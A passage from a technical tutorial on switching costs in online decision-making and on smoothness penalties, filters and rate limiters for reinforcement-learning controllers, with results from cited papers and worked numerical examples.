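Better guarantees need some structure in the task costs. The original example came from data centres. *A Tale of Two Metrics* (Andrew, Barman and colleagues, 2015) describes an operator who decides how many servers to keep active. The task cost combines energy use with the delay customers experience. The switching cost includes powering servers down and up and moving data between them.

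In smoothed online convex optimisation, the task cost must be convex, so the task cost of an action halfway between two others is never more than the average of theirs. If there is also only one number to set, the best possible competitive ratio is 2, however many values that number can take.

Chen and colleagues show that when a system must set *d* numbers at once, no algorithm can guarantee a ratio better than roughly √*d*, even with convex costs. In the standard example, all the numbers start at zero. At each step, the opponent fixes one more of them at either +1 or −1, whichever is further from its present value. With 100 numbers, the system moves at least one unit at each of 100 steps, for a total of at least 100 units. A planner who knows the final position can move straight there, a distance of 10 units.

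Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring steep task costs, which rise by at least α for every unit of distance from the cheapest action. Their algorithm, Online Balanced Descent, works as follows:

1. Look at the current task cost and find the cheapest action.
2. If the distance to that action is less than β times its task cost, move all the way. The designer sets β in advance.
3. Otherwise, pick a level of task cost and find the nearest action that costs no more than this. A lower level means a longer move.
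4. Adjust the level until the distance equals β times the task cost, then move there.

Suppose the task cost is the distance to a target, the system starts 10 units away, and β is 1. It moves 5 units, because that makes the distance moved equal to the remaining task cost. At the next step it moves 2.5 units. The algorithm needs no record of past task costs. Its ratio is at most about 3 plus a term that shrinks as α grows, regardless of how many numbers it has to set.

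Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Smoothed Online Learning*, show that a much simpler rule has a better guarantee. The rule always moves to the action with the lowest immediate cost and ignores the switching cost. Its ratio is at most 2/α, or 1 if α is 2 or more. When α = 1, this bound is 2, compared with 11 for Online Balanced Descent.

Suppose a planner skips a detour and stays a distance *e* from the action with the lowest task cost. This adds at least α*e* to its task cost, while making the detour would add at most 2*e* in switching costs for going there and back. If α is at least 2, making the detour is therefore no worse than skipping it.

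Adding a penalty to the rule does not improve its guarantee. Suppose the system minimises the task cost plus γ times the distance moved. If γ is less than α, it makes exactly the same moves as before. If γ is greater than α, the system may never move, so the ratio has no upper limit. When the task cost rises by exactly α per unit of distance from its minimum, each unit moved towards the minimum would reduce the task cost by α but add a penalty of γ. A heavy absolute penalty caused the same freeze in the last section, and here the threshold is exactly α.

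### When weighing movement pays

Squared switching costs give a different answer. Zhang and colleagues take half the squared distance as the switching cost and require the task cost to grow at least quadratically away from its minimum *v*:

$$f(x) - f(v) \ge \frac{\mu}{2}\,\|x - v\|^2$$

The growth parameter μ measures how quickly the task cost rises as an action moves away from the best one. A system that ignores the switching cost has a ratio of at most 1 + 4/μ. One that minimises the task cost plus a suitable multiple of the switching cost has a ratio of at most 1 + 2/√μ. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2021) proved both bounds in an earlier version of the paper.

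For the task loss (*x* − θ)² in the last section, μ is simply 1/λ, so a small μ means that movement is expensive relative to the task. The last column gives the best ratio that any algorithm can guarantee when the task cost also curves upwards everywhere at least as sharply as the parabola in the condition:

| μ | Equivalent λ | Ignoring movement | Weighing movement | Best possible with the extra curvature |
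|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 41 | 7.3 | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| 16 | 0.0625 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.06 |

When switching costs are high, taking movement into account improves the guarantee almost sixfold. At μ = 16, the rule that ignores movement has the smaller upper bound, but this doesn't prove that it performs better, because an upper bound only limits how badly a rule can do. Under the stronger condition, a well-chosen weight on movement achieves a bound of 1.06.

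The weight in the decision rule should also be lower than the true switching cost. Zhang and colleagues multiply the switching cost by

$$\gamma = \frac{\sqrt{\mu}}{1 + \sqrt{\mu}}$$

With λ = 3, and so μ = 1/3, this is about 0.37, so the system acts as if λ were 1.1 and closes 48% of a gap at each step. The discount makes up for the later savings that a one-step rule leaves out. In the last section, such a rule closed only 25% of a gap at each step with the full λ = 3, while the planner closed 43%.

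Both bounds assume that task costs are never negative, that the system sees each one before acting, and that the system and the planner start from the same action. The growth condition must hold at every step with the same μ. The bound for weighing movement also requires convex task costs and a convex set of actions. Nobody knows whether weighing movement can improve the guarantee without convexity.

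An assistant that writes text meets few of these conditions. It finds out how good an answer was only after giving it, if at all. It may also have several equally good answers that differ widely in wording. In that case, switching between them adds no task cost, so the growth condition fails for every μ above zero and the theorem gives no bound.

### Competitive ratio against regret

Regret is usually the system's total loss minus the loss from holding the best single action throughout. Theorists look for sublinear regret, meaning that the average extra loss per step shrinks towards zero. A good competitive ratio does not guarantee sublinear regret. In the two-mode example, the assistant with the best ratio lost 1,500 over 1,000 steps, while holding either mode throughout would have lost 500. Its regret is therefore 1,000 and grows by 1 with every further step.

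Low regret doesn't ensure a good ratio either. Suppose conditions swap every 500 steps. A system that stays in one mode loses an average of 250 per 500 steps, and any system that does no worse than this has no regret. But a planner who switches at every swap loses only 10 per 500 steps, so a system with no regret can still lose 25 times as much as the planner.

Andrew and colleagues prove that no algorithm can combine sublinear regret with a constant competitive ratio, even if the algorithm is randomised and the task costs are linear functions of one variable. For one-variable problems, they offer a compromise between the two measures. Over a million steps, it can give a competitive ratio of about 11 with regret on the order of 100,000, or a ratio of about 1,000 with regret on the order of 1,000.

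The right measure for a designer depends on the alternative to the system. If the alternative is a fixed setting that people already trust, regret is the relevant measure, because it measures how much worse than that setting the system could be. The competitive ratio is more relevant when keeping a fixed setting would be dangerous.

Zhang and colleagues guarantee both a competitive ratio and low regret, under stronger conditions. Their method combines two algorithms. Its total cost stays within a constant of the first algorithm's and can exceed the second's by an amount of order √(*T* log *T*), where *T* is the number of steps. The system must see the current task cost before acting, the task costs and the range of actions must be convex, and the range must be bounded. When task costs are steep, one algorithm can supply the competitive ratio and the other the low regret. A designer could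 also use a trusted controller as the first algorithm, so that the combination's total cost is never much higher than the controller's alone.

A more demanding form of regret measures the system's extra cost compared with any chosen sequence of actions, and the bound on it grows with how much that sequence moves. Zhang and colleagues' algorithm, Smoothed Ader, runs several copies of a standard learning method, some quick to move and some slow. It outputs an average of their actions, giving more weight to copies with lower combined task and movement costs, so the designer doesn't have to choose the speed in advance. If the comparison sequence moves a total distance of *P* over *T* steps, the regret bound is of order √(*T*(1 + *P*)). For 10,000 steps, this is about 100 against a fixed action and 1,000 against a sequence that moves 99 units, ignoring constants.

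### When only the chosen action's result is visible

The discussion so far has assumed that the system has data on the loss from every possible action, but a deployed system usually gets feedback only on the action it took. A chatbot that refuses a request gets no information about what would have happened if it had answered. Theorists call this a bandit problem, after "one-armed bandit" slot machines, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays out.

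Without switching costs, this lack of information makes little difference to how regret grows. With a fixed number of actions, regret is of order √*T* whether the system sees the results of all of them or only one. Regret can also stay at that order with switching costs if the system sees every result, because it can learn about other actions without switching to them. When there are switching costs and the system sees only the result of the action it takes, *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013), by Dekel, Ding, Koren and Peres, proves that regret is of order *T*<sup>2/3</sup>, apart from logarithmic factors.

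A simple strategy shows where the two-thirds comes from. Divide the *T* steps into blocks of length *B* and keep to one action within each block. The system then switches at most *T*/*B* times. It learns only once per block, from results up to *B* times as large, so the regret from learning is of order *B*√(*T*/*B*), or √(*TB*). Longer blocks reduce the switching and slow the learning, and the two costs are equal when

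$$\frac{T}{B} = \sqrt{TB}, \quad\text{so}\quad B = T^{1/3}$$

For a million steps, the blocks are 100 steps long and each cost is of order 10,000. A system that saw every result would have regret of order 1,000, ignoring constants in both cases.

No strategy avoids the problem, because a system can't compare two actions without trying both. If the losses from all actions rise and fall together, repeating one action for a long time shows how conditions are changing but not whether another action would be better.

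The round figures exaggerate the difference somewhat. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (2026) gives a sharper rate of (*T*/log *T*)<sup>2/3</sup>, which is about 1,700 at a million steps, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants. The gap between the two kinds of feedback still widens as *T* grows.

Designers therefore have reason to look for ways to learn about alternatives without switching to them. A team can run a new policy alongside the old one, record what the new one would have done, and have people judge those choices. This doesn't show what the consequences would have been, but it avoids the switching cost and the risk of acting on the choices.

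### Budgets and forecasts

Some designers would sooner cap change than price it. Wang and colleagues compare a limit on the number of switches with the limit on total movement described earlier. The table gives the order of the best achievable regret over 10,000 steps, with the width of the range and the steepest task cost both set to 1:

| Budget | Regret if it limits the number of switches | Regret if it limits total movement |
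|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2,000 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 400 | 500 | 100 |

More switches always help, but extra movement stops helping once the budget reaches √*T*, here 100, because the obstacle is then missing information about future costs. If the task costs curve upwards strongly enough, a budget that grows only with log *T* is sufficient. But all these figures compare the system with the best fixed action. A system could meet them while adapting badly to a changing situation, so a designer can't use them to work out how large a budget an emergency would need.

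Theory is less useful for rate limits. Wang and colleagues cite work on per-step limits, but that work assumes the system is given a series of future task costs before it acts.

Accurate forecasts of that kind are very valuable. A common method, receding horizon control, plans the next *w* steps, takes the first, and then plans again with an updated forecast. Chen and colleagues report that one version has a competitive ratio of 1 + *O*(1/*w*), so doubling the forecast length roughly halves the bound on the excess over the planner's cost. With squared switching costs and well-behaved task costs, the excess shrinks exponentially as *w* grows. In the two-mode example, a forecast of the next ten steps would let the assistant tell whether a disturbance would last long enough to justify a switch.

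Forecasts tend to fail when conditions change abruptly, which is also when they would be most useful. Zhang and colleagues describe recent algorithms that combine a forecast that may be wrong with a rule that has a worst-case guarantee. The designer has to decide how much to trust the forecast. More trust lowers the cost when the forecast is right but raises the possible loss when it is wrong.

### A real switching cost: changing language models

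The theorems fit best where someone actually pays for each switch, as when an application changes language models during a conversation. A provider can cache its processed form of the conversation so that the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole history for each new message. A different provider doesn't have that cache, so its model has to process the history from the beginning.

In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured the difference by sending the same history to a DeepSeek model that had it cached and to a Qwen model that didn't. They added a unique marker to every sentence so that no part of the text could match an older cache entry.

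| Length of history | First request to the new provider, compared with the old provider's cached charge |
|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 13 times |
| 100,000 tokens | 25 times |
| 200,000 tokens | 26 times |

Almost all of this is the value of the lost cache. The new provider's charge was still 44% to 47% lower than the old provider's charge for reading the history without a cache. The comparison covers only two providers, and they also differ in their prices and in how they divide text into tokens.

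At 100,000 tokens, the extra cost of switching is about 24 times the charge for a cached message. Suppose the new model's better answers are worth two such charges per message. The rule that switches when the accumulated loss from staying equals the switching cost would switch after 12 messages. The more cautious rule, which requires twice that loss, would switch after 24, by which time many conversations would be over.

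Even here, the theory doesn't fit perfectly. The switching cost grows as the conversation gets longer, whereas the distances in a metrical task system are fixed. The cost can also differ by direction, since going back costs more than leaving did if the old provider's cache has expired. When distances differ by direction, the bound that Borodin and colleagues guarantee may grow with the square of the number of states.

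Some routing systems already switch less without any explicit penalty. *MTRouter* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a small network to predict how a task will end if a given model takes the next turn, then chooses the model with the best prediction. On simulated science tasks, this router scored 53.8 at a total cost of $5.70, while an earlier router that switched more often scored 42.1 at $12.60. The routers differ in other ways, so the result does not show that fewer switches caused the improvement. The paper's price list has a single input price for each model and no discount for cached text, so the reported costs probably omit part of the cost of each switch.

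### What the theorems leave open for safety

None of these results limits the size of a single jump. Online Balanced Descent with β = 1 moves 5 units towards a target 10 units away and 50 units towards one 100 units away. The rule that ignores movement makes every jump in full, yet its ratio at μ = 16 is at most 1.25. That ratio is therefore not evidence of smooth behaviour, because a system with no change penalty achieves it.

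Goel and Wierman bound the size of each move, but only when the lowest-cost action itself shifts slowly. If that action never shifts more than ε in one step, then with μ = 4 and their recommended setting, their version of Online Balanced Descent never moves more than about 1.9ε in one step. In a sudden emergency, ε is the size of that action's shift, so the bound permits a jump nearly twice as large.

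A bound on the total also allows one kind of cost to replace another. If the planner's total is 100, a ratio of 3 allows the system 300. That could be 300 small delays, or one violent movement with a cost of 290 and very little else. The guarantee permits both, so a designer who can't accept the violent movement has to forbid it separately with a rate limit.

The theorems also do not show that the path between two safe actions is safe. A car can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, but a gradual change from one to the other steers it into the obstacle. The convexity assumption excludes such cases, because it means that the cost of a point halfway between two actions cannot exceed the average of their costs. Smoothed Ader relies on the same assumption when it averages the actions of its copies, and a steering system that averaged "left" and "right" would hit the obstacle. Metrical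 task systems allow for such obstacles, but their guarantee is the weak 2*n* − 1.

The opponent in all these proofs controls the task costs but cannot change how movement is measured. A trained system may learn to cause large changes through outputs that barely differ, like the short command that scheduled a mass deletion. A bound on the measured switching cost does not limit that damage.

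## Building the penalty into machines that act continuously

In a drone or a robot arm, a motor command turns almost directly into movement, so the size of a change in the command is a fair guide to the harm it can do. Penalising large changes during training makes abrupt movements rarer but doesn't rule them out. A filter between the policy and the motors can prevent large jumps, but it delays the commands, and the delay can make a stable machine unstable.

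### Why trained controllers vibrate

Mysore and colleagues built a very simple control task. The controller receives the gap between its position and a goal and outputs how far to move, so the best output is always the gap itself. Several standard training algorithms instead produced controllers that pushed hard one way or the other, almost like a switch, and kept overshooting the goal. The task has no noise or complicated physics, so this back-and-forth motion came from training, whose usual objective doesn't account for smoothness.

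The problem appeared worse when a controller could issue commands much faster than the machine could respond, so designers who can lower the command rate should try that too.

### Comparing actions at successive and similar states

Mysore and colleagues' remedy, Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness (CAPS), combines the two penalties described earlier, a temporal term for successive states and a spatial term for similar ones. Suppose a drone tilts by 10.0 degrees at one step and 10.4 at the next. The temporal term compares the policy's outputs for these two tilts, and is limited to states along the drone's path. The spatial term also covers nearby states in every direction around that path. It might compare the outputs for 10.0 and 9.9 degrees, because a slightly faulty sensor could have reported 9.9.

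Motor commands vary continuously, so training can follow the slope of both terms, which it can't do with the sepsis penalty as printed. A designer could also subtract the penalty from the reward, but the system would then have to learn the penalty's effect indirectly, through estimates of future reward. Ahn and colleagues cite earlier work reporting that such reward penalties can even increase vibration when rewards are sparse. The direct method, however, takes the next state from recorded data, so it gives no credit to an action that avoids the need for a large change later.

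The drone controllers had to make the aircraft rotate at the rates a pilot requested. Mysore and colleagues compared theirs with a conventional PID controller, which responds to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. They also tested Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose reward was engineered for smoothness. The table gives results from real flights:

| Controller | Tracking error (degrees per second) | Current (amps) | Smoothness score × 1,000 (lower is smoother) |
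|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroflight | 5.19 | 22.87 | 4.30 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.37 |
| Both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.16 |

With both terms, the drone drew far less current than with Neuroflight, but its tracking error was 79% higher. Mysore and colleagues considered the error acceptable for flight. All ten controllers they trained this way were fit to fly, whereas only a few of Neuroflight's had been.

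The penalty may not account for all of the improvement, because the new controllers also had a simpler reward. A cleaner test in simulation kept the same reward and added only the penalty. Tracking stayed similar, and peak motor use stayed below 20%. The penalty made a learned controller usable, but the PID controller still tracked best in flight.

Mysore and colleagues expected differences between simulation and reality to hurt the temporal term more than the spatial term. The smoothness score was about 20 times worse in flight than in simulation with the temporal term alone and about 18 times worse with the spatial term alone, so the proportional loss was nearly the same. With both terms, the score was about eight times worse.

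The smoothness score splits the commands into vibrations of different frequencies and averages their strengths, giving faster ones more weight. It can't separate vibration from jumps. One lasting jump of 1 unit halfway through a long run scores about the same as a vibration of 0.74 units either way that repeats every four steps for the entire run. A designer worried about jumps should also report the largest one.

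### Which states count as similar

The spatial term in CAPS draws its nearby states from a cloud of fixed size and penalises differences equally at every distance. If the cloud is too wide, the policy has to respond in the same way to situations that really differ. Kobayashi (2022), in *L2C2*, takes the size of the neighbourhood from the machine's latest movement instead:

$$\tilde{s} = s + u\,(s' - s)$$

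Here *s* is the current state, *s̃* is the similar state, *s′* is the next state, and *u* is a random number between roughly −1 and 1, chosen separately for each sensor reading. If a drone's tilt changed by 0.4 degrees and its height by 2 cm, the current state is compared with states within 0.4 degrees and 2 cm of it. The penalty weakens as the similar state gets farther from the current one.

Kobayashi tested this on four simulated tasks with noisy sensors. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the return (the total reward in a run) was 2,763 with L2C2, and the average change between actions was 0.531. With no penalty, the return was 2,724 and the average change was 0.635. With CAPS, the return was 911 and the average change was 0.002. The CAPS policy's output hardly changed at all, which is the collapse that an excessive weight can cause.

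The CAPS weights were small, at 0.01 and 0.05, but Kobayashi took them from published code and didn't tune them for these tasks. The result is better evidence that weights don't transfer between training set-ups than that CAPS can't work. Later tests by Ahn and colleagues were also less favourable to L2C2, which produced rougher control than no penalty on four of five tasks when used with the training algorithm PPO.

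The ASAP method, from *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (Kwak and Hwang, 2026), uses no artificial states. It treats two states as similar if both could have followed from the same previous state. A second output of the policy network predicts the next action from the previous state, and training pulls the actual action towards this prediction. Over six simulated tasks, ASAP reduced the smoothness score (lower is smoother) by an average of 43.3% with PPO and 27.9% with SAC, another common training algorithm.

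This definition risks suppressing useful reactions along with noise. States that follow from the same previous state differ only in what that state could not reveal, which includes both sensor noise and a sudden gust of wind, and the penalty weakens the response to both. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the return with PPO fell from 2,902 to 2,691 under ASAP. Kwak and Hwang suggest that ASAP smoothed too much where the robot needed rapid changes.

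Results on simulated robot arms were mixed. In a reaching task, the average distance from the target fell from 0.90 to 0.62 cm. In a cube-lifting task, the average return barely changed, but its standard deviation doubled because some training runs failed to learn the task properly.

Ahn and colleagues question whether a separate spatial term is necessary. Suppose states *u* and *v* can both lead to the same next state *s′*. The temporal term pulls the action at *u* towards the action at *s′*, and does the same for *v*, so the actions at *u* and *v* also move closer together. Writing π(*s*) for the policy's action in state *s*, they prove that, on average,

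$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(u) - \pi(v) \rVert^2 \;\le\; 2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \pi(s) - \pi(s') \rVert^2$$

The proof uses the fact that the mean squared distance between two independent draws from the same distribution is twice the variance, and that the mean squared distance between a draw and any fixed point is at least the variance.

The theorem covers only states that share a possible next state. Nearby states often do, but that is an assumption about the machine. In the tests, a temporal penalty alone made policies about as insensitive to sensor noise as several spatial penalties did, except on a lunar-lander task with SAC. Temporal and spatial penalties gave similar returns at moderate smoothness, but the temporal penalty preserved much more of the return at greater smoothness, probably because it lets the policy respond differently to states that don't follow one another.

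### Zigzags, ramps and jumps

A temporal penalty can treat steadily turning a steering wheel and shaking it as equally abrupt. For example, the outputs 0, 1, 2, 3 change by 1, 1 and 1, while the outputs 0, 1, 0, 1 change by 1, −1 and 1. If the penalty adds up these changes and ignores their signs, it is 3 for both.

Lee, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning*, penalise the differences between consecutive changes, known as second differences. The steady sequence has second differences of 0 and 0, so it incurs no penalty, while the zigzag has −2 and 2 and incurs a penalty of 4.

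Their full method, Grad-CAPS, also scales each second difference by the distance covered over two steps:

$$\lvert a_{t+1} - 2a_t + a_{t-1} \rvert \,\tanh\!\left(\frac{1}{\lvert a_{t+1} - a_{t-1} \rvert}\right)$$

The tanh function never exceeds 1. It is close to 1 when the action has returned to where it was two steps earlier, and small when the action has moved a long way. (In practice, a small constant prevents division by zero.) Adding a sudden jump to the comparison shows what the scaling does:

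| Outputs | First differences | Squared first differences | Second differences | Second differences, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 3, 3 | 3 | 9 | 6 | 1.9 |

The scaled penalty is lower for the jump than for the zigzag, and nearly the same for any large jump: a jump of 300 gives 2.0. A steady ramp incurs no penalty however steep it is, so 0, 100, 200, 300 scores 0. Grad-CAPS therefore penalises shaking. Penalising squared first differences would work better for preventing sudden shifts, and a drug dose that must not rise too fast also needs a penalty on first differences.

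The experiments fit this reading. In one, the controller had to follow a square wave, a signal that jumps between two levels. It earned a reward of −14.3 both with Grad-CAPS and with no penalty, but −18.6 with CAPS, which smoothed the jumps away. Grad-CAPS didn't prevent the jumps, which is an advantage only when they are correct.

On Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, CAPS reduced the average change between actions by 39% but lost 22% of the reward. Grad-CAPS reduced the change by only 10% but lost no reward. Lee and colleagues used a weight of 1 for both penalties, and a lighter CAPS penalty might have given a similar result to Grad-CAPS. In their wave tests, they did vary the weight, from 0.05 to 3. Grad-CAPS performed consistently across that range, while CAPS zigzagged more at low weights and followed the waves poorly at high ones.

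### Raising the weight during training

Ahn and colleagues' method, CATS, uses a squared temporal penalty whose weight rises linearly from zero during training. After *k* of *K* training steps, the weight is λ*k*/*K*. The policy first learns which actions earn reward, and then training smooths those actions.

In five of six comparisons, the rising weight gave a higher return than two fixed weights, one equal to its final value and the other to half of it. There was some reason to expect otherwise, because Mysore and colleagues suspected that a policy that learns to vibrate early in training can get stuck doing so, which would favour a full penalty from the start. On Ant with SAC, the return was 4,251 with the rising weight, 3,129 with the fixed half weight, 2,572 with the fixed full weight and 3,656 without a penalty. The full weight gave the smoothest control of the four, so its lower return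 may be partly due to the extra smoothness. The half weight is the more informative comparison because it gave almost the same smoothness as the rising weight.

The next table gives Ahn and colleagues' results with PPO on three walking robots. Each cell shows the return, followed by the smoothness score:

| Penalty | Ant (four legs) | Hopper (one leg) | Walker (two legs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,411 / 1.46 | 2,658 / 1.16 | 3,510 / 1.68 |
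| CAPS | 1,873 / 1.22 | 2,440 / 0.47 | 3,626 / 0.51 |
| L2C2 | 1,262 / 1.52 | 2,704 / 1.50 | 3,342 / 1.74 |
| Grad-CAPS | 2,354 / 1.18 | 3,309 / 0.58 | 3,384 / 0.63 |
| ASAP | 2,807 / 1.11 | 2,780 / 0.44 | 3,754 / 0.49 |
| CATS | 2,973 / 0.13 | 3,002 / 0.22 | 4,071 / 0.41 |

Across all five tasks and both training algorithms, CATS reduced the smoothness score by an average of 63.2%, and its mean return never fell below that of the policy without a penalty. The gains in return are less certain than the gains in smoothness, because the margins of error on Hopper and Walker are mostly around 500 points or more. The comparison with the other four penalties also favours CATS, because Ahn and colleagues tuned its weight for these tests but took the settings for the others from Kwak and Hwang's work.

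They then moved policies from simulation to a real robot arm, which had to hold its hand near a target for one second. With no penalty, the arm stayed within 10 cm of the target every time in simulation but for only 8.3% of 36 real targets. CAPS raised the figure on the real arm to 50.0% and CATS to 72.2%. Within 5 cm, the figures were 2.8% without a penalty, 0% with CAPS and 16.7% with CATS. Smoothing helped the policies transfer to real hardware, but none was accurate enough for precise work. In ten attempts each at placing a cube, CAPS succeeded six times, CATS five and the policy without a penalty four, but ten attempts are too few to rank them.

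### Smoothing the estimate behind the policy

Many training algorithms use one network, the critic, to estimate the future reward of each possible action, and another, the policy, which learns to choose the action with the highest estimate. When two estimates are nearly equal, the best choice can jump, as the sepsis system's doses did. *POISE* (2026) therefore applies the penalty to the critic.

Picture the critic's estimates for a single motor command as a hill with its peak at the best command. When the state changes, the slope at the old peak changes by some amount *u*. If the hill has curvature *B*, then approximately

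$$\text{shift of the best command} = \frac{u}{B}, \qquad \text{value lost by keeping the old one} = \frac{u^2}{2B}$$

Suppose *u* is 0.2. On a sharply curved hill with *B* = 2, the best command moves by 0.1, and keeping the old one loses 0.01. On a nearly flat hill with *B* = 0.1, the best command moves by 2, and keeping the old one loses 0.2. POISE adds a penalty proportional to *u*²/*B*, so training produces critics for which keeping the old command loses little. The penalty uses the absolute value of *B*, with a minimum, because *B* can be negative or close to zero.

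The penalty could be dangerous in an emergency. It lowers the critic's estimate of the loss from keeping the old action, even when the true loss is large, so the policy may change its action too little.

*POISE* reports tests on six simulated tasks, with five training runs for each method. These are the returns and smoothness scores on the three walking robots with TD3, an algorithm in which the policy follows the critic closely. PAVE is an earlier penalty on the critic:

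| Penalty | Ant | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,856 / 2.16 | 3,595 / 2.65 | 4,596 / 1.82 |
| CAPS | 4,912 / 1.92 | 2,822 / 1.71 | 5,259 / 1.85 |
| Grad-CAPS | 5,500 / 1.79 | 3,164 / 1.27 | 5,049 / 1.34 |
| ASAP | 4,744 / 2.11 | 2,685 / 1.81 | 4,834 / 1.54 |
| PAVE | 5,583 / 1.77 | 2,840 / 1.04 | 5,501 / 1.49 |
| POISE | 5,559 / 0.73 | 3,208 / 0.56 | 4,503 / 0.36 |

Across the six tasks, POISE improved smoothness by an average factor of 5.9, compared with 2.2 for PAVE. Every penalty reduced the mean return on Hopper. POISE reduced it by 11%, but this figure is probably optimistic because the researchers chose the penalty's weight for each task using the same runs they report. With a single weight chosen beforehand on separate runs, the return on Hopper was 2,672, or 26% lower than with no penalty. With SAC, POISE improved smoothness by an average factor of 2.3, and its mean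 return on Hopper was 15% lower.

These tests didn't include CATS, and scores from different papers aren't comparable. With SAC and no penalty, for instance, Hopper's smoothness score is 1.51 in Ahn and colleagues' tests but 0.78 in *POISE*. Both CATS and POISE lengthen training but don't slow the finished policy. CATS added 19.8% to training time in one test, while POISE made each training update take about three to six times as long.

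### Filtering the output while the machine runs

A filter takes the policy's command *x<sub>t</sub>* and sends the machine an output *y<sub>t</sub>*. Three simple kinds are common:

- Clipping keeps the output within a fixed range, such as 30 degrees of steering either way, but allows it to cross that range in one step.
- A rate limiter moves the output from its previous value towards the command by at most *r* per step.
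- A low-pass filter moves the output a fixed share *k* of the way, so that *y<sub>t</sub>* = *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *k*(*x<sub>t</sub>* − *y*<sub>*t*−1</sub>). This is the same response as that of the short-sighted system with a squared penalty, with *k* = 1/(1 + λ).

Suppose the command jumps from 0 to 10 and stays there, or else alternates between −1 and 1 at every step:

| Filter | First four outputs after the jump | Share of the vibration that remains |
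|---|---|---|
| None | 10, 10, 10, 10 | All |
| Clipping at 8 | 8, 8, 8, 8 | All |
| Rate limit of 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | All |
| Low-pass, *k* = 0.25 | 2.5, 4.4, 5.8, 6.8 | One seventh |

The low-pass filter works well against vibration but, like the squared penalty, sets no upper limit on the size of a jump. The rate limiter does set that limit, but it lets small vibrations through unchanged.

Adding any filter to a policy after training is risky. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a well-trained controller for their simple task, using settings that worked well with a PID controller. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused a total loss of control. The policy had learned to control a machine that responded immediately, but the filters added a delay.

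Tests in *POISE* show that learned policies can be fragile when their timing changes. When each action had to last four steps instead of one, policies trained with POISE lost 42% of their return on Hopper and 34% on Walker, while those trained with the other methods all lost between 81% and 100%. The POISE policies also handled sensor readings that arrived one step late better than most. A smoothness penalty in training may therefore make a policy easier to filter later.

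#### Why the previous output must be an input

A designer can include the filter in training so that the policy learns to work with it, but the policy then needs the filter's previous output as an input. Suppose a rate limiter allows a change of at most 2 per step and the policy commands 10. If the previous output was 0, the machine receives 2, and if it was 8, the machine receives 10. Without the previous output, the policy's inputs can be identical in both cases, even though the same command has different effects. The sepsis policy needed its previous dose as an input for a similar reason.

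For a rate limiter or the low-pass filter above, one extra input per motor is enough, because each stores only its previous output. That input must be the filtered command the machine received, not the unfiltered one. A filter that averages the last eight commands requires seven extra inputs per motor, one for each of the previous seven commands.

Mysore and colleagues found that policies trained through a filter without this history could fail to learn at all. With the history, training succeeded on simple tasks but not on the drone. CAPS avoids this problem because it compares the policy's outputs in two recorded states, which requires no memory of the last command. But a CAPS policy without that memory can't move gradually from the position where a person left the controls. If a driver hands back control with the wheel at 20 degrees and the policy outputs 0, the steering command changes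 to 0 immediately.

### How a limiter can make a machine oscillate

Consider an unstable machine whose error grows by 20% at each step unless the controller corrects it:

$$\text{next error} = 1.2 \times \text{error} + \text{output}$$

The controller commands −1.2 times the error, which would remove any error in one step. Now add a rate limit of 2, and start with the output at 0. An error of 5 still disappears within five steps, after a small overshoot. An error of 12 does not:

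| Step | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 9 | 14 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 12 | 10.9 | 0.5 | −10.5 | −19.1 | 2.7 | 28.4 |
| Output | 0 | −4 | −8 | −4 | 2 | 8 | −4 |

By step 4, the error is almost zero, but the output has reached −8 and can return by only 2 per step. It stays negative for several more steps and drives the error far past zero. The controller then corrects in the other direction, but that correction also arrives late, and each swing is larger than the last.

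The limiter adds no delay to small corrections, so the machine would appear stable in a test with an error of 5. Engineers have to test it with disturbances large enough to make the limiter act. A low-pass filter would also destabilise this machine if *k* were below one sixth, but the instability would appear even after a small disturbance, which makes the fault much easier to find.

The Saab Gripen, a Swedish fighter that relies on its control system for stability, is a well-known example. Gripens crashed in 1989 and 1993 after the pilot's corrections got out of sync with the aircraft's movements. In the 1993 crash, during a display over Stockholm, the pilot moved the stick so far and so quickly that the control surfaces could not keep up, and the aircraft responded late. A rate limit in software can cause the same delay as this mechanical one.

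### Choosing between a penalty and a limit

A learned penalty is enough when the harm, such as wear, heat or wasted power, builds up over thousands of movements and no single movement is dangerous. It is also the better choice when the machine must sometimes make a large correction at once. The designer should still test the policy in conditions that differ from training.

A hard limit is necessary when a single movement above a known size can injure someone, because none of the training methods guarantees a maximum step size in every state the machine might encounter. A limit can also smooth the transition when a person hands control back to the machine.

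Machines that work close to people will often need both, so that the policy's ordinary commands stay within the limit and the limiter rarely adds delay. The designer can set them up in this order:

1. Set the rate limit from the hazard, at the largest step that does no serious harm.
2. Check that the machine can recover from its largest expected disturbance with the limiter in place.
3. Train the policy with the limiter active and the previous output among its inputs.
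4. Raise the penalty weight until the limiter seldom acts in normal operation, unless the policy starts to fail the recovery test.
5. Record how often the limiter acts in use, because a rise may mean that conditions have moved away from those in training.

The second step can show that no suitable limit exists. In the example above, raising the limit from 2 to 5 would let the machine recover from an error of 12, but if a step of 5 would injure someone, the designer has to change the machine or keep it out of conditions where such errors can arise.

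## Limiting change between versions of a model

A software update can change how a system responds to thousands of familiar situations at once, even while making it more accurate on average. A rate limit on a robot's movements does not prevent this.

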